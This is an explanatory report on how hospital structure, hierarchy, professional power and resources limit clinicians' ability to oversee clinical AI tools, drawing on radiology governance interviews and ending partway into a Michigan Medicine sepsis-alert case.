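# Organisational barriers to clinician-led oversight of AI in hospitals

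## Who decides about AI in a hospital

A clinical AI tool is software that uses a statistical or machine-learning model to inform patient care. Some tools score every patient on a ward for the risk of a dangerous complication and send an alert when the score passes a set level. Others mark suspected bleeding on a brain scan or draft consultation notes. Any of these tools can go wrong after a hospital starts using it. The hospital's patients may differ from those whose records the developers used, staff may change how they record data, or the vendor may release a new version. Hospitals therefore need oversight procedures, which are standing rules or routines for checking, limiting, changing or stopping a tool.

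Clinicians are often the first to notice that an AI tool is failing. They are the health professionals involved in patient care, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists, and the medical physicists and clinical scientists who look after equipment and measurements. Noticing a fault doesn't give them power over the tool, because several departments and committees share that power in American and British hospitals. A clinician who wants a tool tested or switched off may have to persuade each of them.

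### How a hospital is organised

Most hospitals divide their clinical work by specialty, such as cardiology for the heart and radiology for scans. A senior doctor heads each department, which usually has its own meetings, habits and budget.

Doctors and nurses on the same ward answer to different people. In England, the medical line runs from doctors in training up to consultants, the senior specialists, and each admitted patient has a named "responsible" consultant (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, *'Team-in-the-loop'*, 2023). A nurse reports to the ward's nurse manager, and through more senior nurses to a chief nurse. American federal rules make the separation explicit by requiring every hospital in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, to have an organised nursing service under a registered nurse, who decides how many nurses each area needs (Code of Federal Regulations,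 2020). Doctors can order treatments that nurses then give, but cannot decide how nurses divide their shift. When doctors ask for an alert that goes to nurses' phones, they therefore make work for people they do not manage.

Outside the clinical departments, the IT department runs the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main patient-record software. Its analysts extract data from the EHR and build alerts in it. Procurement negotiates contracts, and a quality and safety department collects incident reports and audits care. Morgan and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the NHS AI Lab and Health Education England, which found that English hospitals had trouble keeping digital specialists, partly because the hospitals paid them on the administrative and clerical scale. Few of these specialists held senior posts, and they had no voice in high-level decisions.

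The board is a hospital's highest authority. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations makes it legally responsible for the hospital's conduct, and it appoints the chief executive. The doctors form their own body, the medical staff, which answers to the board for the quality of medical care and needs the board's approval for its bylaws. Federal rules do not require the board to include a doctor, but the board must consult the head of the medical staff. HHS, the federal health department, expects this at least twice a year.

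English law goes further. Public hospitals there belong to NHS trusts or foundation trusts, whose boards must include a finance director, a doctor or dentist, and a nurse or midwife, according to NHS Providers' *NHS provider organisations* (2024). The government's 2026 Health Bill at first dropped the two clinical seats for foundation trusts. Ministers tabled an amendment to restore them after the Royal College of Nursing and others objected that the change seemed to demote clinicians, according to the committee debate in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 29* (2026). A board seat gives a profession a voice in strategy and spending, but the board is far removed from the wards where alerts misfire.

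### Who buys, configures and switches off a tool

A clinical department often starts the purchase of a specialised tool, such as a scan reader. Procurement then handles the contract, and IT checks security and the connection to other systems. A tool built into the EHR can take a shorter route, because the hospital already has a contract with the vendor and IT may only need to turn the tool on. Many hospitals now also have a governance committee that reviews AI tools before or during use, with powers that range from advice to veto. In *Preparing healthcare organisations for using artificial intelligence effectively*, Scott, van der Vegt and colleagues (2025) advise Australian hospitals to have such a committee approve contracts and deployments and keep a register of every tool. The register would record each tool's version, responsible staff, last review date and results of local validation,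 which means testing the tool on the hospital's own patients and data. They would have a chief health AI officer chair the committee. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from an American surgeons' society, gives the same officer the job of vetting new tools, monitoring their performance and phasing out poor ones.

These are recommendations, and practice is less consistent. In the survey behind *Environment Scan of Generative AI Infrastructure for Clinical and Translational Science* (2024), 22 of 36 respondents at American research institutions described decisions to adopt generative AI as centralised and top-down. The sample is small and does not include ordinary community hospitals.

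Once a hospital has a tool, configuration determines the score at which an alert fires, the wards where the tool runs and the staff who receive the alerts. IT analysts normally have the access rights to change these settings, but the hospital has to ask the vendor to change some of them. Vendor updates can also change how a tool behaves without anyone on the wards having decided on the change. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that the hospital keep its own record of the version in use and reassess the tool after material changes, because the hospital remains responsible for authorising it locally.

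Switching a tool off takes both permission and technical means, and different people tend to hold them. A doctor can ignore an alert, a head of department can tell staff to stop using a tool, and IT can stop the software from running. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical radiology department that uses a tool to look for bleeding on head scans. The radiologist corrects the individual report, a radiology governance committee restricts the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected uses, then informs the digital health team and the vendor. Some hospital plans specify in advance who can stop a tool. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) gives the example of a plan for software that predicts length of stay, which named clinical owners with authority to stop the software if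 it behaved abnormally. Scott and colleagues add that whoever switches a tool off must also manage the work that has come to depend on it.

### What counts as clinician-led oversight

In clinician-led oversight, clinicians can start, shape and enforce the oversight procedure. Much of what is called human oversight does not meet this definition. For example, a radiologist may see that the software has marked a harmless calcium deposit as a bleed, and report the scan as normal. This decision to act against a tool's output is called an override. It protects that patient, but the software will mark the next such deposit the same way.

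Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight. They distinguish it from systemic oversight, which means watching results across many cases and then retraining the system or changing the work around it, and from compliance oversight, which means enforcing regulations and contracts. In their general examples, a radiologist provides real-time oversight, a system designer provides systemic oversight and a hospital compliance officer provides compliance oversight. A clinician limited to the real-time role can report a pattern to the others but must wait for them to act. Gaube and colleagues warn against arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

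A seat on a committee may also give a clinician little control. The member may see only the tools that others put on the agenda, or the committee may have no say over tools already in use. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital that involved physician "EHR champions" from several specialties in everything from defining the tool's purpose to testing its interface, with a one-hour review session before launch. The hospital's medical leadership decided to launch the tool. Doctors therefore had control in one sense, and the champions had influence, but the paper does not describe the champions as having the power to refuse the tool.

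A clinician who wants to lead has to propose, justify and implement a change. Proposing means bringing a concern or a new rule to people who can act on it. Justifying means giving them evidence and reasons good enough to act on. Implementing means getting the change into the software and the daily work, and continuing to check afterwards (post-deployment monitoring).

In an invented example, a hospital uses a vendor's model that scores patients for the risk of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and alerts the ward when the score is high. A junior doctor works on a ward where many patients have had weak kidneys for years. She thinks the model treats their usual blood results as signs of new injury. To propose a change, she first has to find out who is responsible for the alert: her consultant, the IT help desk, the safety department or the governance committee.

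She needs data to justify the change. Her memory of false alarms is unreliable because annoying alerts are easier to remember than useful ones. An analyst has to pull six months of alerts and match them to later laboratory results. Suppose the analyst finds 1,000 alerts, of which 120 (12%) came before a real injury. With a higher threshold for patients with known kidney disease, the model would have sent 400 alerts, of which 100 (25%) were right. The ward would have had 580 fewer false alarms but lost 20 true warnings. Committee members can reasonably disagree about whether that is a good trade, because it depends on how much of the nurses' time a false alarm takes and how much harm a missing warning does.

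If the committee approves, an IT analyst has to change the configuration, assuming the vendor's software allows a separate threshold for one group of patients. Someone has to tell the nurses, and someone has to check after three months whether the real figures match the forecast. The doctor might spend thirty hours on all this, on top of her clinical work, and her training post on the ward may end before the committee votes.

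### Four factors that decide how far a clinician gets

Departmental structure, hierarchy, professional power and resources each affect the junior doctor's chances. Three older theories of organisations and professions help to explain how.

Departmental structure determines whose cooperation the doctor needs. In *Structure in 5's*, Mintzberg (1980) called an organisation that hires highly trained specialists and gives them considerable autonomy a professional bureaucracy. The specialists coordinate mostly through their shared training, where other organisations rely on rules or supervisors. Committees and task forces handle work that crosses departments. Such organisations have few analysts, because complex professional work is hard to measure and standardise, and their support staff form a separate unit run from the top down. The theory fits the doctor's position well, since she is free to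 treat her patient as she judges best but has no control over an alert that runs on every ward.

Mintzberg also thought that this form of organisation depended on simple technology. A technical system that was sophisticated, automated or able to control the work would "destroy individual operator autonomy in favor of administrative or peer group influence". A risk model in the EHR is all three to some degree, so his account suggests that decisions about it will move from individual doctors towards specialists and committees. He admitted that his types were simplifications, and hospitals have since moved away from the pure type. *Hybrid management, organizational configuration, and medical professionalism* describes a mixed form in a Portuguese clinical directorate (a group of clinical services under its own management). Professionals control the middle managers there, and support staff are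 split between headquarters and the directorate. A ward doctor can reach an analyst in the directorate much more easily than one at headquarters.

Hierarchy affects whether senior staff hear a clinician's concern about an AI tool and pass it on. Hospitals have what K. Surgeon (1990), in *Managing in a Professional Bureaucracy*, calls a "dual hierarchy", which separates the professionals who treat patients from the managers who run the institution. Each profession also has steep ranks of its own. Morgan and colleagues review research on the "authority gradient", the difference in status that can keep junior staff from telling seniors their opinions, and sometimes even relevant facts. A doctor who depends on a consultant for assessments and references may hesitate to criticise an alert that the consultant helped to choose.

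Professional power is an occupation's ability to control its own work and to have its judgement accepted by others. In 1970 the sociologist Eliot Freidson argued that medicine had professional dominance in health care. *The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited* (Wolinsky, 1988) quotes his view that medicine alone had the authority to direct and evaluate the work of others without being directed or evaluated by them. Critics replied that doctors were losing this position. Marie Haug argued that computerised algorithms for assessing symptoms, among other causes, would break medicine's monopoly on knowledge. John McKinlay argued that large organisations were turning doctors into ordinary employees. Freidson answered Haug that doctors still decided what knowledge went into the computers and how to interpret what came out. His answer is weaker when a vendor has built the model and the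 hospital cannot inspect how it works.

Freidson's answer to McKinlay has held up better. He conceded that individual doctors might have lost autonomy, but argued that the profession had kept it, because doctors now took their orders from other doctors. He expected medicine to become more hierarchical, with rank-and-file doctors losing the most. On this view, doctors can be in charge of a hospital's AI while those on the wards have no say in it.

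For the other professions, the more useful idea is jurisdiction, the sociologist Andrew Abbott's term for the link between a profession and its work (*The System of Professions*, 1988). Professions compete for jurisdiction, and new technology creates new areas of work to compete for. Few win full control, so most contests end in a limited settlement. *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries* (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011) sets out five such settlements and applies them to nurses who prescribe drugs. Under subordination, one profession controls the division of labour and another works beneath it. Under advisory jurisdiction, which Abbott thought the weakest form of control, a profession may interpret or partly modify what another does within its own territory. A nurse with an advisory seat on an AI committee is in roughly that position.

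In another settlement, intellectual jurisdiction, one group controls the knowledge and lets another carry out the task. Kroezen and colleagues give British patient group directions as an example: a team of doctors, pharmacists and nurses writes a protocol, and nurses supply medicines strictly within its terms. Many alerts work in a similar way, with a vendor and a committee writing the rule that nurses follow. Kroezen and colleagues reviewed 124 publications and found that jurisdiction over prescribing remained mainly with doctors in most countries. Nurses seemed to gain wider rights where the aim was efficiency. That finding is discouraging for anyone who wants new authority over AI tools, since checking a tool costs money before it saves any.

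Oversight takes money and staff time. Someone has to budget for the analyst's hours in the example, and for the doctor's unless she works unpaid, as some radiologists who organise oversight do. She needs protected time, meaning paid hours for oversight that are free of patient care. Scott and colleagues ask hospitals to give staff such time to learn to use AI tools and to help design them, and the case for giving it for oversight is at least as good. In the United States, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations already makes a hospital's board, medical staff and administrators responsible for allocating adequate resources to measuring and improving the hospital's performance and to reducing risk to patients. The rule sets no amount and does not mention AI. Gaube and colleagues note that targets can work against oversight when a hospital rewards staff for accepting a tool's outputs quickly.

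### Should clinicians lead?

Part of the case for clinician leadership is that clinicians have local knowledge. The junior doctor knew something about her patients that neither the vendor nor the IT department had any reason to look for. *Every nurse an AI nurse* argues that nurses should take part in procurement decisions and sit on the committees that evaluate algorithms, because policies written without them become disconnected from nurses' work. Local knowledge is very useful for suspecting a fault but less useful for measuring it, and the people who have it see only their own wards.

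Another argument is that it seems unfair, and unsafe, to hold people liable for the effects of a tool that they cannot change or refuse. Scott and colleagues expect that, for now, prime responsibility for harm involving AI will probably stay with clinical staff and the hospitals that employ them, particularly where developers rely on contract terms that describe their tools as merely assistive. English courts judge a doctor by the care that a responsible body of fellow practitioners would accept, whatever the software advised. A consultant psychiatrist quoted in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* thought that liability for following bad AI advice would probably fall on the doctor, "because I am the clinician of record".

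How much control clinicians' liability should give them over AI is debatable. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes dividing accountability according to who controls what, with physicians accountable for their judgement in each case, hospitals for local validation and monitoring, and developers for model design. Under that division, clinicians' liability supports giving them the right to override a tool and have it stopped, but gives much less support to having them run the validation themselves.

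The most obvious objection to clinicians leading AI oversight is that most lack the statistical training to tell whether a model has got worse or whether a month of bad results is chance. *From Agents to Governance* accepts this even for clinicians who specialise in AI governance. They would supervise changes to models and link the medical staff with the technical teams, but leave the technical audits to others. A clinician can lead without doing the calculations, as long as someone who can do them is obliged to respond. Lack of time is harder to get around, because someone else has to cover a clinician's patients during each hour spent at a committee.

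Clinicians also have interests of their own. Freidson considered medicine a powerful profession, but he thought its autonomy had an inherent flaw, because a profession that only its own members may judge can be lenient with them. *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession* recounts his charge that physicians used their individual autonomy to frustrate attempts to monitor the quality of their work. Monitoring an AI tool often means monitoring the people who use it, since an audit of overrides will show which doctors were wrong to override. A specialty may also want to protect its authority. *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy* reports research in which AI appeared to threaten radiologists with a loss of authority to other clinical professions, so a radiology department that reviews a tool for use by emergency doctors has a stake in the outcome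 of the review.

If each department oversees its own tools, standards will differ. Cardiology may test a model on a year of local patients while another department relies on the vendor's brochure, and a patient who moves between them is treated under both standards. Scott and colleagues count fragmented ownership and unclear accountability among the reasons that AI projects fail. A hospital-wide committee can set one standard, but it is further from the wards. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends both a named clinical owner for each tool and an oversight body that approves in advance what the tool is for, what staff must monitor and how they report incidents. The hospital still has to decide whether the owner can suspend the tool alone or must wait for the oversight body's next meeting.

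## Radiology departments in the US and UK: clinicians who set up oversight themselves

Radiology departments had to face questions about overseeing AI before most others, because so many AI tools read or process scans. By February 2025 the FDA, the US medical device regulator, had authorised 1,016 AI-enabled devices, 778 of them for radiology, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025). Hospitals often bought such tools without giving anyone the job of overseeing them, and some clinicians took it on themselves. In *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine*, Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025) interviewed 22 people to find out how this oversight worked in American and British hospitals.

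### The 22 interviews

Half of the participants worked in the United States and half in the United Kingdom, at 15 institutions in total. Ganesh spoke to each by video for 45 to 60 minutes between March 2024 and March 2025. Eight were radiologists. Another eight were mostly medical physicists and clinical scientists, though the study lists them as "radiation oncologists", which normally means doctors who treat cancer with radiation. The rest were three clinical researchers, two people from industry and a former regulator.

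The researchers recruited participants through their professional contacts, at radiology and radiation oncology conferences, through social media, and by asking participants to suggest others. They sought people with experience of using or governing AI. Ten of the 22 worked on governance inside their own hospital, and six had no governance role. All but one of the American participants came from academic medical centres, which tend to adopt new technology early and have more money and research staff. Only three of the British participants worked at equivalent institutions.

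Interviews with 22 people can show how an oversight committee gets started and what gets in its way. When participants from different hospitals and countries describe the same obstacle, it is probably not specific to one workplace. The study doesn't measure how common such committees are, and clinicians who tried to start one and gave up are less likely to be in a sample like this than those who succeeded. Ganesh and colleagues interviewed no hospital IT staff, so the complaints about other departments come from one side only. The study's information about poorer hospitals is also second-hand. One researcher coded all the transcripts, and a colleague reviewed two of them.

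Pew's interviews go only a little further beyond the large centres. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Methodology* (2025), they included 28 people in American hospitals. Fourteen of the hospitals had 500 or more beds, and three were rural. Participants in Pew's project wanted much the same things as those in the Ganesh study: testing at each site, governance teams drawn from several professions, and structured monitoring once a tool is in use.

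The title of the Ganesh study comes from a medical physicist at an American academic centre, who called AI "the Wild West in medicine". The physicist's hospital was still writing its AI policy, and other hospitals might have no governance at all. Practice varied as widely in Britain, even though the National Health Service is far more centralised than American health care. Central funds, such as England's AI Diagnostic Fund, had paid for tools, but participants said each hospital governed them according to its own resources.

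### How a committee begins

An American radiologist thought that departments had missed the need for oversight because AI had arrived as a "slow boil". No hospital would expect radiologists to use a CT scanner without training, but AI tools came in one at a time, and each seemed minor. Eventually, the radiologist said, a department realises that "we have 5 tools and we're not really tracking quality for any of these".

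Motivated clinical staff, rather than management, tended to start the hospital committees in the study. Some had governance in their job descriptions, but many volunteered, and some hospitals relied on medical students and residents (doctors in specialty training), who soon move on. A British clinical scientist described doing the work "because we think it's the right thing to do", with no money or other resources.

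Ganesh and colleagues call these people governance entrepreneurs. They adapt the term from "policy entrepreneurs", the political scientists' name for people who put their own time, energy, reputation and sometimes money into promoting a new policy in the hope of benefiting later. Ganesh and colleagues note that the comparison is limited, because governance entrepreneurs work inside steep hierarchies and have to justify their role and win the support of the people above them. If the chief executive says no, a physicist has no one else to ask, whereas a business founder turned down by one investor can try another.

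They also have a difficult case to make, because hospitals buy AI largely to become more efficient and oversight makes it more expensive. Some participants themselves wondered whether AI needed strict monitoring or was just another "software plugin". A manager who takes the second view will see monthly checks as unnecessary because nobody has reported a problem, and a hospital that does no checks has no figures to prove the manager wrong. The best financial argument for oversight is that clinicians may stop using a tool they distrust. A British radiologist said that practitioners had turned against a stroke-detection tool because it was introduced without proper consultation, and that some had switched it off. That partly wasted whatever the hospital or the government had paid for it.

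Other evidence supports what the participants said about unpaid work, at least for Britain. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed six American and ten European radiologists in the spring of 2024. Some had time for AI in their job plans, but one had worked on it "voluntarily without getting paid for this work or even getting time recognised". Another said that an AI project needs a champion because "the amount of work is unbelievable". Chow worked for a radiology AI company at the time and already knew nine of the 16, so this sample is not neutral either, but time was the most common complaint among both the Americans and the Europeans.

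The *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, published in June 2026 by the Royal College of Radiologists, the British radiologists' professional body, shows that consultants have little time to spare. Between 2015 and 2025, the time in the average consultant's job plan for teaching, research, leadership, service improvement and other work away from patients fell from eight hours to six. The college regards six hours as the bare minimum for revalidation, the regular review doctors must pass to keep practising, and says that consultants with only that much lack time for clinical governance. The average consultant who sets up an AI committee therefore does it at the expense of other duties or in the evenings. Over the same decade AI became routine, and three-quarters of departments now use it.

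### Specialty silos and overlooked physicists

Clinicians tend to notice the tools closest to their own work. One participant, a medical physicist in the United States, had seen radiologists concentrate on software that detects disease, while physicists thought more about software that helps produce the image. The physicist worried that the resulting policies would be too narrow, and wanted rules for all AI in radiology. Even those rules would not cover other departments. If software checks head scans for bleeding and sends its results to emergency doctors, a radiology committee cannot set rules for the emergency department.

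One American committee began with AI in radiology and then widened its remit to imaging in general, and one of its members expected it to cover AI in medicine eventually. A wider remit calls for more kinds of expertise. Another American committee included physicians, imaging scientists, nurses, IT staff and an ethicist, and a British one had patients on both its main panel and a separate patient panel. A medical physicist who was considering whom to invite doubted that such a varied committee could work efficiently. The doubt is reasonable when the members are volunteers, since a nurse may give up an afternoon for a meeting that is mostly about image reconstruction.

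Some founders had published guidance to work from. One American radiologist's committee followed the recommendations of *Implementation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2022 road map that covers who should choose the tools and how to assess them, bring them into clinical practice, monitor them and maintain them. Using published guidance probably also helps to persuade sceptical superiors, who may be more willing to copy other hospitals than to trust a junior colleague's own design.

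Many of the people who pushed hardest for formal governance were medical physicists and clinical scientists. They had relevant skills because they already test imaging equipment and track its performance over time. But hospitals sometimes deployed AI without asking them. A British clinical scientist explained that the profession is rarely represented at senior level in NHS trusts, "so they wouldn't even know to come and find us". Several physicists and scientists, in both countries, objected that hospitals expected them to advise on the quality of tools they had not helped choose.

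They had something to gain from saying so, because governance gave them a say in decisions. In Abbott's terms, they were claiming jurisdiction over a new area of work. People outside the profession agreed with them, which helps their case. Chow and colleagues interviewed only radiologists, some of whom named medical physicists as useful members of an AI governance group. Chow and colleagues also noticed that their participants hardly used statistical monitoring, and suggested that governance groups may lack the non-clinical expertise this requires.

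In February 2026, the British societies for radiographers, radiologists and medical physicists jointly called for recognised roles and protected time for AI work, according to SoR's *The AI healthcare ‘revolution’ must be led by expert clinicians* (2026). Mark Knight, president of the medical physicists' society, asked for a workforce with "the capability and authority to assure these systems in clinical practice". The joint call suggests that many hospitals had not yet provided such roles or protected time.

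### Buying a tool without testing it

Local validation is most useful before a hospital commits to a tool, but British participants said that procurement rules made such early testing hard. One radiologist said that the hospital asks suppliers for evidence and scores what they send, with no real mechanism for trying each tool on the hospital's own data. The radiologist was trying to persuade procurement colleagues to treat AI differently, but expected this to be difficult because the scoring system is "the legally agreed way to procure things".

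Suppliers' documents don't include the most important information about a tool, which is its accuracy on local patients. One radiologist, who had already deployed several tools, thought that a CE mark meant that a tool would work on a particular hospital's data. A British clinical scientist explained that the mark shows only that a product meets European regulatory requirements. Procurement staff might argue that scoring written evidence treats all suppliers alike and protects the hospital from legal challenge. A local test is harder to run fairly, since every supplier would need the same scans, technical help and length of trial.

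Local testing is still possible under the rules. Some hospitals in the study ran pilots in "shadow mode", in which the tool analyses real scans in the background while the hospital collects figures on its performance. Some then gave the tool to a small group of users and held focus groups. However, several participants said that manufacturers were reluctant to offer trial periods, and others did not know how long a trial should last. Length matters most when the condition is rare. If one scan in 200 shows a certain kind of bleed, a trial on 2,000 scans will include about ten cases. If the tool misses two of them, those misses could be due to poor accuracy or chance.

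Getting data-protection approval can add further delay. Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, followed five NHS hospitals that agreed to deploy the same tool for finding spinal fractures on existing CT scans. Approval took between 5 and 13 months. Each hospital required a different set of documents and had only one person handling them, often with no cover for holidays or illness. At one hospital, the data-protection staff raised further concerns about indemnity and procurement after a year of correspondence, and the hospital and the project team agreed that the hospital should withdraw. All five hospitals had an experienced partner in Oxford that gave them its completed paperwork to copy, but a clinician trying to set up a three-month trial alone usually has no such help.

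The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) proposes that vendors give hospitals a summary of the data on which they trained each model, including its limitations. Hospitals would then be better informed when they score written evidence. A hospital could see, for instance, that a vendor had trained its model on hardly any scans from older patients, but it would still not know how the tool performs on the hospital's own scans.

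### Short grants and monitoring that nobody owns

Large institutions with support from senior leaders had no trouble paying for governance. Some British participants had to apply for short-term grants from charities or through AI fellowships. The lead clinicians in the spinal-fracture project also depended on a grant to pay for the time they spent on approvals. Grants suit work that ends, such as writing a policy or running a pilot, but monitoring has to continue for as long as the hospital uses the tool, so it is the first work affected when the money runs out.

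Even where there was money, participants disagreed about who should do the monitoring. Some thought each department should check its own tools, while others preferred a national body or an independent third party. A British clinical scientist saw little point in planning the details "until someone agrees whose responsibility it is". In practice, some committees did the monitoring themselves. Others left it to a clinical champion or whoever had wanted to buy the tool, so the person expected to report a tool's faults was the one keenest on it. An American radiologist outside the academic centres said the hospital trusted vendors to report performance because it lacked the resources to do anything else.

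Committees also struggled to get departments to report. A British participant said so much effort goes into the initial approval that later monitoring becomes "an afterthought", and departments are surprised when a committee asks for monthly reports. The same participant pointed out that a human staff member doing the same work would be subject to audit, review and appraisal.

Measuring a tool's accuracy is also difficult. Chow and colleagues found that the usual method was to compare the tool's results with the radiologists' reports by hand, after the event. This method assumes the report is correct, so a bleed that both the radiologist and the tool miss counts as an agreement, and a finding that the tool correctly spots but the radiologist overlooks counts as the tool's error. Some departments give radiologists a button for agreeing or disagreeing with the tool. One participant objected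 that users click it more often for errors than for normal results, so the totals are a poor guide to the tool's accuracy.

Ten of the 16 radiologists in that study were not monitoring AI at all, but many of their projects were still in early testing, which weakens this as evidence of neglect. In January 2026, the Royal College of Radiologists described a problem that arises when AI use is further along. Every new tool needs its own monitoring arrangements, but hospital departments have very little guidance on surveillance, while manufacturers have extensive guidance. The college wants a single national system through which clinicians can report errors and receive quick warnings about problems elsewhere.

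A well-funded department can oversee its AI by itself. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology software team at the Mayo Clinic, a large American academic hospital group, that has put 17 algorithms into clinical use since 2019 and has recently increased its monitoring of them. But the Mayo team built these algorithms itself, and few hospitals have a team that could do this.

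For the others, shared services may be more realistic. The American College of Radiology runs Assess-AI, which tracks the performance of imaging tools in real use, according to *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*. In Britain, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, by Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), used a computer simulation to study the feasibility of a shared monitoring service. Such services could take over much of the measurement, but each hospital would still need someone with the time to read the results and the authority to act on them.

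### Veto or advice

The founders of a committee also have to decide what it can do about a tool its members think is bad. A participant from an American academic centre said their committee was not usually "in the business of" rejecting things. It sent proposals back for better documentation or a stronger justification. The participant feared that if a committee said no too forcefully, "people are gonna find ways to go around it". A department might, for example, get a tool as an add-on to software it already owns, or describe it as a research project. The committee would then know less about the hospital's AI than it did when it only gave advice.

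Other committees see themselves as gatekeepers. The same participant knew of some that aim to reject tools they do not expect to be useful, and compared these committees to a "toll booth". A British clinical scientist called their own committee's process a "gateway", mainly for commercial products. Several people from American academic centres described a series of thresholds a tool had to meet before the hospital deployed it.

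The argument for a veto is that the people who start these committees have little power. An advisory committee depends on the goodwill of those it advises, who may be heads of department with their own budget and a preferred product. If a clinical scientist advises one of them to wait for local validation, the department may start using the tool anyway. A veto would also give departments a reason to provide the monitoring data that they otherwise treat as optional.

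A few volunteers cannot assess every tool quickly or well, and patients miss out when a committee blocks or delays a tool that works. The fear that departments will bypass their committees is plausible, but the study includes no case of one doing so. A department has few ways around a committee if procurement will not sign a contract and IT will not connect the software without the committee's approval. Governance entrepreneurs cannot impose these requirements themselves, so they need executives to do it. Some hospitals, including Duke Health and UW Health, have formal, hospital-wide committees.

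A committee could also approve tools readily but set a stricter standard for keeping them in use, with powers like those in Gaube and colleagues' hypothetical radiology department, where the overseers can suspend a tool and require an update or retraining. This seems to suit a small committee better than a veto on purchases, because evidence from the hospital's own patients is harder to dispute than a prediction about a product that nobody there has used. However, it requires someone to collect that evidence, which nobody was doing in many of these hospitals.

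### Who takes the blame

Most participants believed the clinician bears final responsibility when AI is involved in a patient's care. They usually meant the person who signed the report or acted on it. Some gave legal liability as the reason, and others mentioned professional norms, duties to patients or the vendors' refusal to accept responsibility. Fewer put the main responsibility on the hospital or wanted to share it with the vendor. One British clinical scientist thought nobody should be responsible if everyone had done their best in good faith.

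Ganesh and colleagues warn that clinicians could end up in a "moral crumple zone", a term from M. C. Elish's 2019 article on people who work with robots and other automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

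Whether the term fits depends on how much the clinician could have known and changed. A radiologist who reads a head scan marked by software can see the whole scan and override the marks. If she signs a wrong report, it is fair to hold her largely responsible, although heavy workloads and a habit of trusting the software make overriding harder. But suppose the software also decides the order in which she reads scans, and an update moves small bleeds to the end of the queue without her having any way to know. If she reads one correctly but four hours late, blaming her for the delay would put her in the position Elish described. This update is hypothetical, but the Royal College of Radiologists reports that its members worry about unannounced or poorly explained changes to AI systems.

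A real case in the Ganesh study falls somewhere between the two. A British radiologist had heard of a scan on which the software reported a haemorrhage but the radiologist reading it found none. The treating doctor could see the software's result and did not accept the radiologist's opinion. The doctor insisted on confirmation that there was no bleeding, so the radiologist had to phone a specialist at another centre in the middle of the night. The radiologist was responsible for the report but could not control who saw the software's result or how much they trusted it.

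Even some participants who began by firmly accepting final responsibility conceded that it would be less clear who was responsible if AI worked more autonomously. A few American radiologists said they would look to the car industry to see how the law might develop. The participants had accepted responsibility only for tools that assist them. None of this shows that courts or hospitals are blaming clinicians for faults they could not control. The Royal College of Radiologists noted in 2026 that there was still little case law on the failure of healthcare AI, so the moral crumple zone is a risk that follows from how hospitals divide the work, not yet a documented pattern.

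Newer evidence suggests that clinicians want to keep control of decisions without carrying all the liability. In *From resistance to reliance*, Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 radiologists in the Netherlands and Switzerland, and 15 said humans should continue to oversee AI. The MHRA, the British regulator of medicines and medical devices, received 761 responses to a public call for evidence on healthcare AI. Its *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings* (2026) reports strong agreement that accountability should not rest with a single person or institution. Respondents disagreed about whether the clinician, the healthcare provider or the manufacturer should be liable when AI contributes to harm. The respondents are not a representative sample, but their answers go against the idea that the clinician's final responsibility settles who should be liable.

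The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which had asked for this evidence, published its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* in September 2026, with a government response to follow. The commission proposes that manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each have distinct responsibilities. Contracts between manufacturers and providers would set out what each must do to control risks, partly so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" (quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). Such a contract could require a vendor to announce its updates and supply performance data. The hospital would still have to decide whether radiologists, physicists or a central team should do its share of the work, and whether to pay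 them for it.

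## Michigan Medicine: testing a vendor's sepsis alert

Many of the clinicians who set up radiology committees could neither test a tool on their own patients nor withdraw it. Clinicians at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's academic health system in Ann Arbor, did both with a widely used sepsis alert. The hospital's AI governance committee paused the alerts in April 2020. In June 2021, the committee's chair and other Michigan researchers published a test showing that the model behind the alerts performed much worse than its vendor had reported.

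### A sepsis score in the patient record

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that can damage organs. It affects 1.7 million American adults a year, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Patients do better when treatment starts early, but early signs such as fever and a fast heart rate are easy to mistake for other conditions, so hospitals want software that spots sepsis before their staff do. Federal agencies also judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation.

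The Epic Sepsis Model comes from Epic Systems, whose electronic health record (EHR) software more than half of American hospitals use. Epic developed the first version on about 405,000 patient encounters and released it in 2018. It is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up items in a patient's record, each with a fixed weight, and converts the total into a probability. Hospitals found the model easy to adopt because it sits inside the EHR. By 2021, 170 of Epic's customers were using it in hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

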